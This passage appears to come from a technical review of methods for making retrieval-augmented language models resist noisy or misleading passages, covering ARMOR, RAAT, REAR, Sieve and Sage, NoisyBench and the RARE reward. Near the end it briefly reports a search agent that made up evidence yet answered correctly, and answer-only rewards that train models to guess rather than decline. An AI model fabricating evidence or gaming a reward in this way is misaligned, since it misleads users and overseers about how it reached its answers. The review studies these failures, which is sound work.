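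The hard stage, which introduced the deliberate noise, added only half a point. The full curriculum also made the reader only slightly less sensitive to noise. When an unrelated passage replaced one of the five test passages, average EM fell by 1.91 points for the reader trained on the full curriculum and by 2.18 for the reader trained on the top five results. With a counterfactual passage, the drops were 1.87 and 2.03 points.

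Studies of other kinds of training found that order matters somewhat more. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested curricula in pretraining. Models trained on a curriculum's data in shuffled order beat those given fully random training, but models that kept the curriculum's order did better. The comparison slightly favours the ordered version, because the researchers cut off the data where that version had scored best. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a 31-million-parameter model was less accurate through most of training when the same examples ran from hard to easy.

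The order of training examples might matter less for a reader that has already finished pretraining. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), which fine-tuned models to design neural networks, a random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of five steps, though its results were less stable and the study tried only one random order. Huang and colleagues suggest that their model did not need a gradual increase in difficulty because it was already fairly capable. Given 32 attempts per question, the untrained model reached a joint F1 of 44.40 on MuSiQue, close to the Max-trained model's score.

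### ARMOR: choosing what to practise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a separate project from CL-RAG, split noise robustness into three sub-tasks and scheduled those instead of the number of distractors. The reader breaks a multi-hop question into smaller questions, and for each one it must do the following:

- Knowledge boundary perception: decide whether to search or answer from memory. If the model's direct answer would be wrong, searching earns 1 and not searching earns −1. If the direct answer would be right, not searching earns 0.5 and searching earns −0.5.
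- Retrieval verification: label each passage as "golden", "inconsequential" or "irrelevant", which roughly correspond to gold passages, related noise and unrelated noise. There is no label for counterfactual noise.
- Robust reasoning: answer correctly despite the noise. GPT-5 grades the answer from 0 to 5, and a linear formula converts the grade to a reward between −1 and 1.

The verification reward depends on how confident the reader is. It equals $\tanh(6m)$, where $m$ is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label. For example, if these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, $m$ is 0.3 and the reward is about 0.95.

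A warm-up stage first fine-tunes the reader on 4,963 worked examples from 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue. The examples show when to search, how to label passages and how to answer each smaller question. Reinforcement learning then runs for 857 rounds of ten questions, with two attempts per question.

### Absolute Learning Progress

In each round, a scheduler called the teacher picks one sub-task $\tau$, and the reader trains on that sub-task's reward plus a format reward. A score $r_n(\tau)$ on validation questions then shows how well the reader does the sub-task after round $n$. The Absolute Learning Progress (ALP), a measure that ARMOR takes from a 2019 paper by Portelas and colleagues, is

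$$\mathrm{ALP}_n(\tau) = \big|\,r_n(\tau) - r_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\big|$$

where $r_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier score. The table shows an invented example with success rates:

| Sub-task | Earlier | Now | Change | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
| Labelling passages | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answering | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

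A schedule based on loss would train answering the least, because answering still has the highest success rate. A schedule based on the signed change in success rate would do the same, because the reader is getting worse at answering. Using the absolute value of that change puts answering well ahead of labelling, so a skill that the reader is forgetting gets more training again.

ARMOR uses the best earlier score as $r_{\text{old}}$ rather than the most recent one. If answering stayed at 0.80 after peaking at 0.90, its ALP would remain 0.10 even though the score was no longer changing. This keeps training focused on a forgotten skill until it recovers. But a single lucky score can set a peak that the reader never reaches again, and the teacher would then keep treating random variation as progress.

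The teacher keeps a weight $w_n(\tau)$ for each sub-task and picks sub-tasks with probability

$$p_n(\tau) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_n(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} w_n(\tau')} + \frac{\gamma}{3}$$

The second term gives every sub-task a minimum probability of being picked. Over 857 rounds, ARMOR's formula for $\gamma$ gives about 0.17, so each sub-task's probability is at least 5.5%. This minimum matters because the teacher only scores the sub-task it has just picked. If the reader gets worse at another sub-task, the teacher may not detect it until it picks that sub-task again, which at the minimum probability happens about once in 18 rounds.

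After each round, the weights change according to

$$w_{n+1}(\tau) = w_n(\tau)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\hat r_n(\tau)}{3}\Big) + \frac{e}{3T}\sum_{\tau'} w_n(\tau')$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. For the chosen sub-task, $\hat r_n$ is its ALP divided by the probability of choosing it, and for the others it is zero. The division makes up for the fact that rarely chosen sub-tasks have fewer chances to gain weight. The last term gives all sub-tasks a small equal boost so that old results gradually matter less. The weights move slowly. Starting from equal weights, an ALP of 0.12 raises a sub-task's probability from 33.3% to about 33.7%.

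Wang and colleagues call this meta-learning because the teacher learns which practice changes the reader most, while the reader learns the skills. The teacher consists of little more than the three weights and a record of past scores; it is not a neural network. Measuring progress by scoring all 1,727 validation questions after each round would take far more computation than the 20 attempts used for training.

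ARMOR also changes how GRPO computes advantages. With two attempts and only two possible choices, such as searching or not searching, both attempts often earn the same reward. GRPO then gives both an advantage of zero. ARMOR instead subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If both attempts earn 0.5 in a batch with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, each gets an advantage of 1. However, an attempt can now get a high advantage just because its question is easy.

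### What ARMOR gained

The test used ordinary search results, about half of which were unrelated to the question. HotpotQA was absent from training. The table gives correctness, meaning GPT-5's grade converted to a percentage:

| Reader | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 47.63 | 24.00 | 45.07 | 38.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, warm-up only | 70.41 | 38.67 | 47.53 | 52.20 |
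| Qwen3-1.7B, ARMOR | 79.14 | 54.67 | 57.73 | 63.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 59.32 | 16.00 | 50.27 | 41.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, warm-up only | 71.01 | 32.00 | 45.67 | 49.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARMOR | 77.81 | 42.67 | 66.93 | 62.47 |

For Qwen, the warm-up accounts for slightly more than half of the total gain. This complicates the comparison with RAG-RL, which averaged 42.56 on the same model but without the warm-up. Wang and colleagues left the warm-up out because its reasoning format would have conflicted with RAG-RL's.

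GPT-5 supplied both the answer reward and the main test score, so some of the gain could reflect biases in its grading. EM and F1 also rose, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But Qwen's reported EM on HotpotQA (58.00) is higher than its F1 (54.86), and one of those scores must be wrong because every exact match also has an F1 of 1.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave readers five passages and varied how many were noisy, from none to all five. ARMOR still reached 69% correctness when four were noisy, while the other methods' scores fell steeply.

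### Did the teacher's choices matter?

The ablations replaced the teacher with a random choice of sub-task or with a fixed sequence. Others rewarded only the final outcome or restored GRPO's usual advantages. All used Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training after the warm-up | Advantages computed over | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.20 |
| Teacher (ARMOR) | whole batch | 63.85 |
| Random sub-task | whole batch | 48.09 |
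| Fixed sequence of sub-tasks | whole batch | 33.51 |
| Outcome reward only | whole batch | 41.12 |
| Teacher | each question | 54.54 |
| Outcome reward only | each question | 52.14 |

The teacher beats random choice by 15.76 points and the fixed sequence by 30.34. Wang and colleagues attribute the fixed sequence's poor result to forgetting. That is plausible, but they report only answer quality in the ablation, so it does not show which skills the reader lost.

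Both alternatives also left the reader worse than the warm-up alone. The teacher improved on the warm-up by 11.65 points, so its larger lead over the alternatives overstates what it added. Batch-wide advantages may have caused some of the damage. With only an outcome reward, they lowered correctness from 52.14 to 41.12. With GRPO's usual advantages, the teacher led outcome-only training by only 2.40 points. Wang and colleagues did not test random choice with the usual advantages, so it is unclear whether the teacher would still have a large lead in a more stable setup. The scores are averages of three runs, but the paper does not report how much the runs varied.

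These results are consistent with the shuffling test in RAG-RL. RAG-RL changed the order of easy and hard contexts for a single task with a constant reward. ARMOR switches between sub-tasks with different rewards, so training on one can undo progress on another, and timing may matter more.

Still, the teacher changes both how often and when the reader practises each sub-task. For Qwen, it first favoured search decisions and moved towards labelling passages after about 300 rounds. For Llama, it increasingly favoured search decisions. Wang and colleagues interpret these patterns as a curriculum suited to each model, but a high ALP can also come from forgetting or an unstable score. Choosing sub-tasks at random, in the same overall proportions as the teacher did, would show whether the timing mattered or only the proportions.

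## Does teaching a model to flag noisy passages improve its answers?

ARMOR trains the reader to label passages as well as to answer, but its ablations never remove only the labelling. RAAT uses a simpler version, in which the reader learns to classify its context by type of noise while it learns to answer. A second task like this is called an auxiliary objective.

Teaching a model to flag noisy passages could improve its answers because both tasks use the same internal representation. At each token, the model condenses what it has read so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. A small classifier can predict the type of noise from $h$, and the model's output layer predicts the next word from the same $h$. Training the classifier also changes the layers that produce $h$, so that noise becomes easier to detect. The model could then use this information to give a noisy passage,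 such as a false cast list, less weight when it answers.

But nothing forces it to. The output layer scores each candidate word $w$ by multiplying $h$ with a vector $u_w$. If the second task shifts the hidden state by $\delta$ just before the answer, the gap between the scores of "Steve" and "Jason" changes by

$$(u_{\text{Steve}} - u_{\text{Jason}})\cdot\delta$$

When this product is zero, the reader is as likely as before to choose the wrong name, even if the classifier has improved. The MisleadQA tests showed that models sometimes follow noise they have identified.

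### RAAT's classifier

Fang and colleagues add a linear layer to Llama-2-7B that gives a probability to each of four labels: gold passage only, or gold passage with unrelated, related or counterfactual noise. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Averaged over the four contexts $x'_1, \dots, x'_4$ of a question, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log P_\theta(k \mid x'_k)$$

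and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}}$ was 1.264. A classifier that guesses uniformly gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.25, so its loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The total is then $2 \times 1.264 + 1.386 \approx 3.914$. If the classifier learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss falls to 0.105 and the total to 2.633, even if the answers have not improved.

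Fang and colleagues describe each label as applying to the whole context, not to a single passage. They also describe no use of the label when the reader answers, so the classifier can influence answers only by changing the model during training. Even a perfect label would be of limited help, because a counterfactual label means that one of the two passages is false but doesn't identify which one.

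The labels come from the way the contexts were built. In their code repository, Fang and colleagues describe the labelling as manual, but the steps they list are largely mechanical, such as a text search to check whether a passage contains the answer. A model can also easily guess the gold-only label from length alone, without judging any passage, because that context has one passage and the others have two.

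In the earlier ablation, removing the classification loss lowered average EM by only 0.52 points and F1 by 0.49, which could be due to chance. EM fell most with counterfactual noise, by 0.90 points. Recognizing noisy passages should matter most there, but this difference could also be due to chance.

### What the clustering plots can show

Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of noise recognition inside the model. They gave the four kinds of context to three trained readers and recorded the hidden state of the last token. They then plotted these states in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours in the original space close together.

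The types of context did not form clear clusters for the reader trained on gold passages or for RetRobust. Fang and colleagues took this as a reason to add the classification loss. In RAAT's plot, the counterfactual contexts lie far from the other three types, which remain close together.

This suggests that RAAT's hidden states distinguish counterfactual contexts from the others. The classification loss may not be the cause, though, because RAAT was also the only one of the three readers trained on deliberately counterfactual passages. A plot of RAAT trained without the classification loss would have tested this.

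The overlap among the other types is hard to interpret too. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a hidden state, so types that overlap in the plot may still be easy for a classifier to separate. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable, so the wide gap around the counterfactual contexts is a poor measure of how strongly the model distinguishes them. The classifier's accuracy on new contexts would be a more direct measure, but Fang and colleagues do not report it.

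### Labelling each passage separately

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *E2E-AFG*, also train a classifier alongside the reader, but theirs predicts separately for each passage whether it contains the answer. Their reader is Flan-T5-XL, an older design in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the answer. The classifier works on the encoder's output, which the decoder also uses. An attention layer compares the question with each passage, and a small network then makes the prediction.

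The context also includes a "pseudo-answer", a short text that Llama-3 writes beforehand in response to the question. For Natural Questions, these texts contained the correct answer only 40% to 47% of the time, depending on the prompt. The classifier judges pseudo-answers the same way it judges passages.

The training labels come from automatic rules that use the correct answer. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a text is positive if it contains the answer string. This can mislabel a passage that mentions the right name for another reason. Other tasks use word overlap or a measure of how likely the model is to produce the correct answer when given the text. The total loss is

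$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\sigma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \sigma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the answer loss. The reader did best with $\sigma$ between about 0.2 and 0.3. Its scores declined at higher values and dropped sharply at 0.9, where the loss gives answering little weight.

As in RAAT, the predictions do not remove anything, and the decoder still receives every passage. Jiang and colleagues compared this with a reader that had the same passages and pseudo-answers but no classifier. They also tested FILCO, in which a separate model selects useful sentences before the reader sees them. The table gives EM on Natural Questions:

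| Method | One passage | Three passages | Five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 41.64 | 50.84 | 52.22 |
| FILCO | 46.65 | 54.38 | 62.03 |
| E2E-AFG | 48.48 | 56.92 | 63.24 |

The classifier adds 6 to 11 points in this comparison, if the first reader had otherwise the same training. Jiang and colleagues say all the methods share the same model architecture, but they do not describe how they trained the comparison readers.

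Their ablation gives a smaller estimate. With one passage, removing the pseudo-answer lowered EM from 48.48 to 44.76, and also removing the attention layer lowered it to 43.60. Removing the rest of the classifier lowered EM by another 3.57 points, to 40.03, but that drop measures the effect of a simplified classifier in a system without pseudo-answers. Adding pseudo-answers raised EM by 3.72 points with the full classifier and only 1.61 without any classifier, which suggests that the classifier helps the reader decide when to trust a pseudo-answer.

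Even 3.57 points is about seven times RAAT's 0.52. One likely reason is that answering a question is mostly a matter of finding the passage with the answer, not of naming the type of noise. RAAT's reader also had less room to improve, since it already scored 81.71 EM without the classification loss.

### Letting the judgement guide the answer

A reader can also state its judgement before it answers, so that the answer can depend on it. If the model writes a judgement $j$ and then an answer $y$, the ordinary training loss, before any averaging over tokens, splits into two parts:

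$$-\log P_\theta(j, y \mid x') = -\log P_\theta(j \mid x') - \log P_\theta(y \mid x', j)$$

The first part trains the reader to recognize noisy passages, and the second trains it to answer with its own judgement of them in its context. RAAT does not link recognition to answering in this way.

Two well-known methods from 2023 teach a model to flag noisy passages. Self-RAG, by Asai and colleagues, trains a model to write special tokens that mark whether a document is relevant. Chain-of-Note, by Yu and colleagues, has the model write an analysis of the documents that picks out the usable parts. According to *REAR* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024), both methods use ordinary fine-tuning on data labelled by GPT models.

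Wang and colleagues argue that written yes-or-no judgements are too coarse. Their own method, REAR, gives each document a numerical score and works in three steps:

1. The model reads the question and one document, and a linear layer turns the last hidden state into a relevance score.
2. Another layer turns the score into a vector and feeds it back into the model, which then writes an answer. A low score is meant to make it rely on memory, and a high score on the document.
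3. After repeating this for ten documents, the system chooses one of the ten answers.

The choice can depend on the relevance score alone. A second version also sets the score to zero and measures the probability the model still assigns to its answer. This extra step added only 0.22 points of exact match (EM) in the ablation.

The training labels average a yes-or-no label $y_d$ for document $d$ with a score $s_{\text{ce}}$ from a small reranker of 110 million parameters:

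$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{ce}} + y_d)$$

In an invented example, the reranker scores the correct General Hospital cast list 0.9, the Jason Gerhardt passage 0.7 and the passage on tin 0.02. Only the cast list contains the answer, so the labels are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.01. With yes-or-no labels, the last two passages would be marked equally useless.

The total loss combines a yes-or-no relevance loss, a ranking loss and an answer loss. The ranking loss compares pairs of documents:

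$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = -\sum_{i,j:\, s_i > s_j}\log(\sigma_i - \sigma_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is the label of document $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the model's probability that the document is relevant. A correctly ordered pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.51. If the lower probability falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.22. When the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the published formula is undefined because it takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the actual program presumably uses a variant. The answer loss covers useful documents and distractors. Wang and colleagues chose distractors that were neither obviously irrelevant nor so relevant that they might contain the answer.

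Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on Natural Questions and tested on that dataset and three others. REAR averaged 47.10 exact match (EM), compared with 41.82 for RetRobust's method. Self-RAG scored 40.02 on Subspan EM, a more lenient metric.

The systems differed even more in how accurately they judged relevance. On Natural Questions, REAR classified 74.0% of documents correctly, compared with 56.6% for RetRobust's reader and 19.8% for Self-RAG. Most search results do not contain the answer, so Self-RAG's low score suggests that it marked nearly every document as relevant. If so, its special tokens would give it little protection against noise.

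Better judgement went together with better answers, but the ablation on Natural Questions doesn't isolate the effect of recognition:

| Version of REAR | Chose a relevant document | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.79% | 53.13 |
| Written judgement instead of a score | 13.80% | 38.14 |
| No ranking loss | 66.54% | 51.88 |
| Less selective choice of distractors | 61.99% | 49.00 |
| No training on distractors beside gold documents | 49.25% | 25.54 |

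Every version still judges relevance. The version in the second row uses a written judgement instead of a numerical score, and its 15-point drop comes mostly from choosing documents badly. The published averages imply that about half of the top search results were relevant, so always choosing the top result would have done much better than that version's 13.80%.

In a more useful comparison, REAR scored 46.79 on Natural Questions when it received only the top search result and 51.41 in the main experiment, when it chose among ten documents. (The ablation gives the full method 53.13, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.) Choosing by relevance score therefore seems to add four or five points, although part of that gain comes from having nine more documents.

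When given only the top result, REAR outperformed Self-RAG only if that document was irrelevant, answering 20.1% of questions correctly compared with 6.2%. Both answered about 73% correctly when the document was relevant. The low relevance score may have led the model to rely on its memory, but training it to answer despite distractors could have the same effect. Repeating the test with a constant relevance score would separate the two explanations. In the ablation, removing the distractor training hurt performance the most.

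REAR also measures relevance, not truth, and a counterfactual passage can be as relevant to a question as a gold passage. Because REAR reads each document separately, it cannot detect disagreements between them. Chain-of-Note reads the documents together and could in principle compare them, but this requires more computation because the number of token comparisons in attention grows with the square of the input length. For ten 150-token documents and a 100-token prompt, reading everything at once takes about four times as many token comparisons as reading the documents one by one.

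### Filtering passages and declining to answer

A separate classifier can screen retrieved documents before the answering model runs. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) puts a 149-million-parameter classifier, the Sieve, in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Sage. The Sieve takes the question and all five retrieved documents as input. If it estimates at least a 50% probability that the documents include conflicting or misleading evidence, the system declines to answer without running the Sage. Otherwise, the Sage either answers or reports that the documents lack the answer.

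The Sieve and the Sage train separately, so teaching the Sieve to recognize noisy passages cannot improve the Sage's internal representations. The Sieve trains with a two-label cross-entropy loss on 418 clean document sets and 396 sets with a conflicting document. The labels come from searching for the correct answer and from an entailment model, and a language model writes the conflicting documents. The Sage trains with the ordinary answer loss on 8,000 sets that contain the answer and 800 that do not.

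Won and colleagues also trained the Sieve to recognise missing answers, which gave it three labels instead of two. The types of document set then overlapped more in t-SNE plots. Won and colleagues suggest that the extra label made the Sieve worse at detecting subtle contradictions. RAAT's four-label classifier might have the same problem, although these plots have the same limits as RAAT's.

Recognition also gets harder as the number of documents grows. Won and colleagues gave GPT-4o a gold document with one other document and asked how the two were related. It was almost always right, but its accuracy dropped significantly when it had to judge five documents at once. RAAT's contexts never contain more than two passages, so its classifier's task is easier than it would be in a normal search system.

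Won and colleagues' main results score a system on both answering and declining, so they don't directly measure whether its answers improve. A response counts as correct if the system answers correctly from a clean set of documents, or if it declines when the answer is missing or the documents include a distractor. The distracted sets still contain a gold document, but a system that finds the right answer there gets no credit. On one version of Natural Questions, the score was 66.4% after fine-tuning only the Sage, 76.9% after fine-tuning only the Sieve, and 79.6% after fine-tuning both. But 126 of the 226 test sets are distracted, so a system that flagged every set would score at least 56%.

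The results on RAG-Bench, which Won and colleagues adapted for this test, show the cost of declining. The table separates correct answers on the 912 clean sets from the score on all 4,052 sets:

| System | Correct answers on clean sets | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 444 | 12.5% |
| DTA-RAAT, trained to answer despite noise | 726 | 17.9% |
| Sage alone, trained to decline on noisy documents | 659 | 39.7% |
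| Sieve and Sage | 574 | 36.8% |

DTA-RAAT answered the most clean sets correctly, but it never declined, so it got no credit on the other 3,140 sets. The Sage alone beat the two-part system on both measures. The Sage alone also had the higher overall score on two other datasets, while the two-part system scored higher on four and tied on one.

Declining to answer makes sense in medicine, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. But a reader that declines also misses questions it could have answered. On 327 questions from another version of Natural Questions, adding a conflicting document to the context lowered the untrained reader's accuracy from 32.4% to 24.5%, so the reader could still answer many of them. A document that denied the correct answer raised accuracy to 54.7%, probably because it repeated the right name.

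The system can also use the Sieve to clean up the documents. When the Sieve flags a set, the system removes each of the five documents in turn, checks the remaining four, and passes a cleaned set to the Sage. Removing one document at a time would not be enough if a set contained two distractors. On flagged distracted sets, this method gave 86.7% accuracy for 113 Natural Questions examples and 94.3% for 71 examples from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. Won and colleagues compare these scores with the 24.7% and 38.0% from keeping the original refusal, but not with the Sage's accuracy when it answers from all five documents, which would show how much the filtering improved its answers.

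## How are reasoning models and search agents trained to cope with distractors?

Most of the models described so far received a fixed set of passages and wrote a short answer. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, and each word it writes becomes context for the next. If it accepts a claim from a distractor early on, later steps can build on that claim without returning to the passage. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of accepting a false claim at each step and never corrects itself. A chain of 10 steps then stays free of false claims 82% of the time, but a chain of 50 steps does so only 36% of the time. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so longer chains aren't necessarily worse.

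A search agent writes its own queries and reads the results before deciding what to do next, so a distractor can also change the next query and the passages it returns. An agent that took Jason Gerhardt for the actor in General Hospital might search for Gerhardt's biography next and get only passages about the wrong man.

*Lost in the Noise*, by Lee and colleagues, gives an example of a reasoning chain going wrong. The model was asked for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. It correctly identified the state as Texas from the documents. It then went through irrelevant passages about Tennessee, Lake Superior and a town in New York, considered the correct answer, Fort Davis, and dropped it. It finally chose Austin because Dell has its headquarters there.

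### NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, NoisyBench, from eleven existing test sets:

- Retrieval: SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME25 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (science).
- Alignment: two sets that look for signs of self-awareness and a survival instinct, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.
- Tool use: the retail and airline versions of TauBench, in which the model handles customer requests.

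Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions: without a distractor, after random documents, after a random chat history, and after a hard distractor. The retrieval sets already included hard distractors. For the other sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro generated texts that are close to the question's topic but don't change its answer. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, which makes the input far longer than in RAG-Bench.

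The seven models all date from 2025. The table gives their average scores:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
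| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The last row contains the largest drop, from 32.4 to 6.3, or 80.6%. But these averages are harmonic means. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_{11}$, the harmonic mean is

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i} 1/s_i}$$

so a single score near zero pulls the whole average down. On the retail tasks, the Llama model fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one score accounts for most of the drop. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the drop with hard distractors is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one. These are still large losses.

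The largest drop in points on a single test was DeepSeek-R1's on BBQ, from 93.0 to 33.7 with hard distractors. One BBQ question mentions a lawyer and a bartender and asks which of them did well in high school, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 87.0 with random documents, although Lee and colleagues cite its drop to 33.7 as evidence that even random text can make a model misbehave. Qwen3-4B's results support that claim better, because random documents lowered its BBQ score from 82.0 to 54.0.

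The extra length explains only part of the harm. When Lee and colleagues mixed several types of noise and kept the total length constant, the mixtures did more damage than any single type. Accuracy also fell and the reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question.

Lee and colleagues then turned the models into agents with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean inputs, but on noisy inputs the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and carry guesses based on a distractor into later steps. They did not test these explanations separately.

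### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues made a dataset called NoisyInstruct to train models against such noise. Its questions come from a public Nvidia collection and cover mathematics, coding, science, conversation and safety. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style hint that helps solve the problem without stating the answer. For example, the hint for a question about two lines tangent to a parabola explains which condition a tangent line must satisfy. Each training example contains the question alone or with the hint, a distractor, or both.

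The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) pays the model for finding the hint among the noise. It enters GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same question, as follows:

1. The model makes three attempts. In each, it gives an answer and copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked reference section.
2. A judge model checks the answer. It also compares the reference section with the hint and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
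3. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage from the sum of its rewards.

The judge is one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The main text names the 20-billion-parameter version and the appendix the 120-billion one.

In an invented example, a correct answer and a correct reference each earn 1 point:

| Attempt | Answer reward | Reference reward | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
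| Right answer, worked out from the hint | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Right answer from memory, after citing the distractor | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, taken from the distractor | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.22 |

GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. With the answer reward alone, training therefore reinforces the second attempt's use of the distractor as strongly as the first attempt's use of the hint. With both rewards, training doesn't reinforce the second attempt.

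Search-R1, a 2025 method, trains search agents mainly by rewarding the final answer. *SOAR* (2026) describes a case in which a Search-R1 model failed to find the evidence it needed, made some up, and still answered correctly. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a correct answer also doesn't show whether the agent used what it found or searched needlessly and then answered from memory.

An answer-only reward also discourages the model from declining questions it can't answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than declining. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured this on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them before Search-R1 training and only 3–14% within 100 training steps, depending on the run. If a wrong answer scored −1 and declining still scored 0, guessing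 would have the higher expected reward only when the chance of success exceeded one half.

Besides separating good reasoning from luck, RARE can reward an attempt that found the hint even when all three attempts get the answer wrong. In that case, the answer reward alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so some of RARE's benefit could come from more frequent feedback.

However, RARE rewards a model for naming the right source even if the model doesn't rely on it. In one output that Lee and colleagues print, the reference section comes after the model has calculated the answer, so it can't have guided that calculation. RAAT's classification loss has a similar weakness, since it rewards the model for recognizing noise whether or not that affects the answer.

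Other researchers reward evidence differently. *SIGHT* (2026) gives an agent 0.2 points if the evidence it extracts contains the correct answer. This needs no judge model, but it also rewards passages that mention the answer for an unrelated reason. *EG-GRPO* (2026) breaks the required evidence into separate claims and has a judge credit each claim to the search step that first found it. RARE, by contrast, gives one reward for a whole attempt, which doesn't distinguish useful searches from wasted ones.

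### What the reward added

Lee and colleagues compared RARE with a special prompt, with supervised fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct, and with reinforcement learning that rewards the answer and format only. The table gives harmonic means over the eleven tests:

| Model | Noise | Untrained | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
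| | random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | hard | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| | random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| | hard | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | hard | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

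The published average for Qwen3-4B with RARE and random documents is 55.5, but the eleven scores behind it give 44.6, which the table uses.

RARE has the highest average in every row, but it beats the answer reward alone by only 0.2 to 6.5 points. The largest gain comes mostly from one test, BBEH-Mini, where Qwen3-4B's score rose from 15.9 to 33.4 with random documents. With random chat, RARE did not raise the model's score on that test. For the two smaller models, the answer reward alone usually accounted for more of the improvement than RARE did.

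RARE had mixed results on the three retrieval tests. With hard distractors, it scored an average of 2.3 points higher than the answer reward for Qwen3-4B and 1.9 points higher for Qwen3-30B, but 3.4 points lower for the Llama model. Differences of this size could come from chance in training.

The untrained Qwen3-4B also scores lower here than in the main NoisyBench results, averaging 35.7 rather than 45.2 with random documents and scoring 18.7 rather than 60.0 on AIME25. The two experiments must have used different settings or model versions. With random documents, the model trained with RARE scores slightly below the untrained model in the main results, so it is unclear how much RARE would improve a model that starts from the higher score.

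Fine-tuning did badly for both Qwen models with every kind of noise. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. Qwen3-30B's drop from 60.1 to 38.4 on AIME25 with random documents supports this explanation. The Llama results are less clear, because fine-tuning with random documents lowered the model's harmonic mean but raised its ordinary average from 36.2 to 41.3.

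### Does longer reasoning make things worse?

Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times, sorted the answers by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer answers. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail tasks and less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every test they examined. Lee and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that more computation at test time gives worse results.

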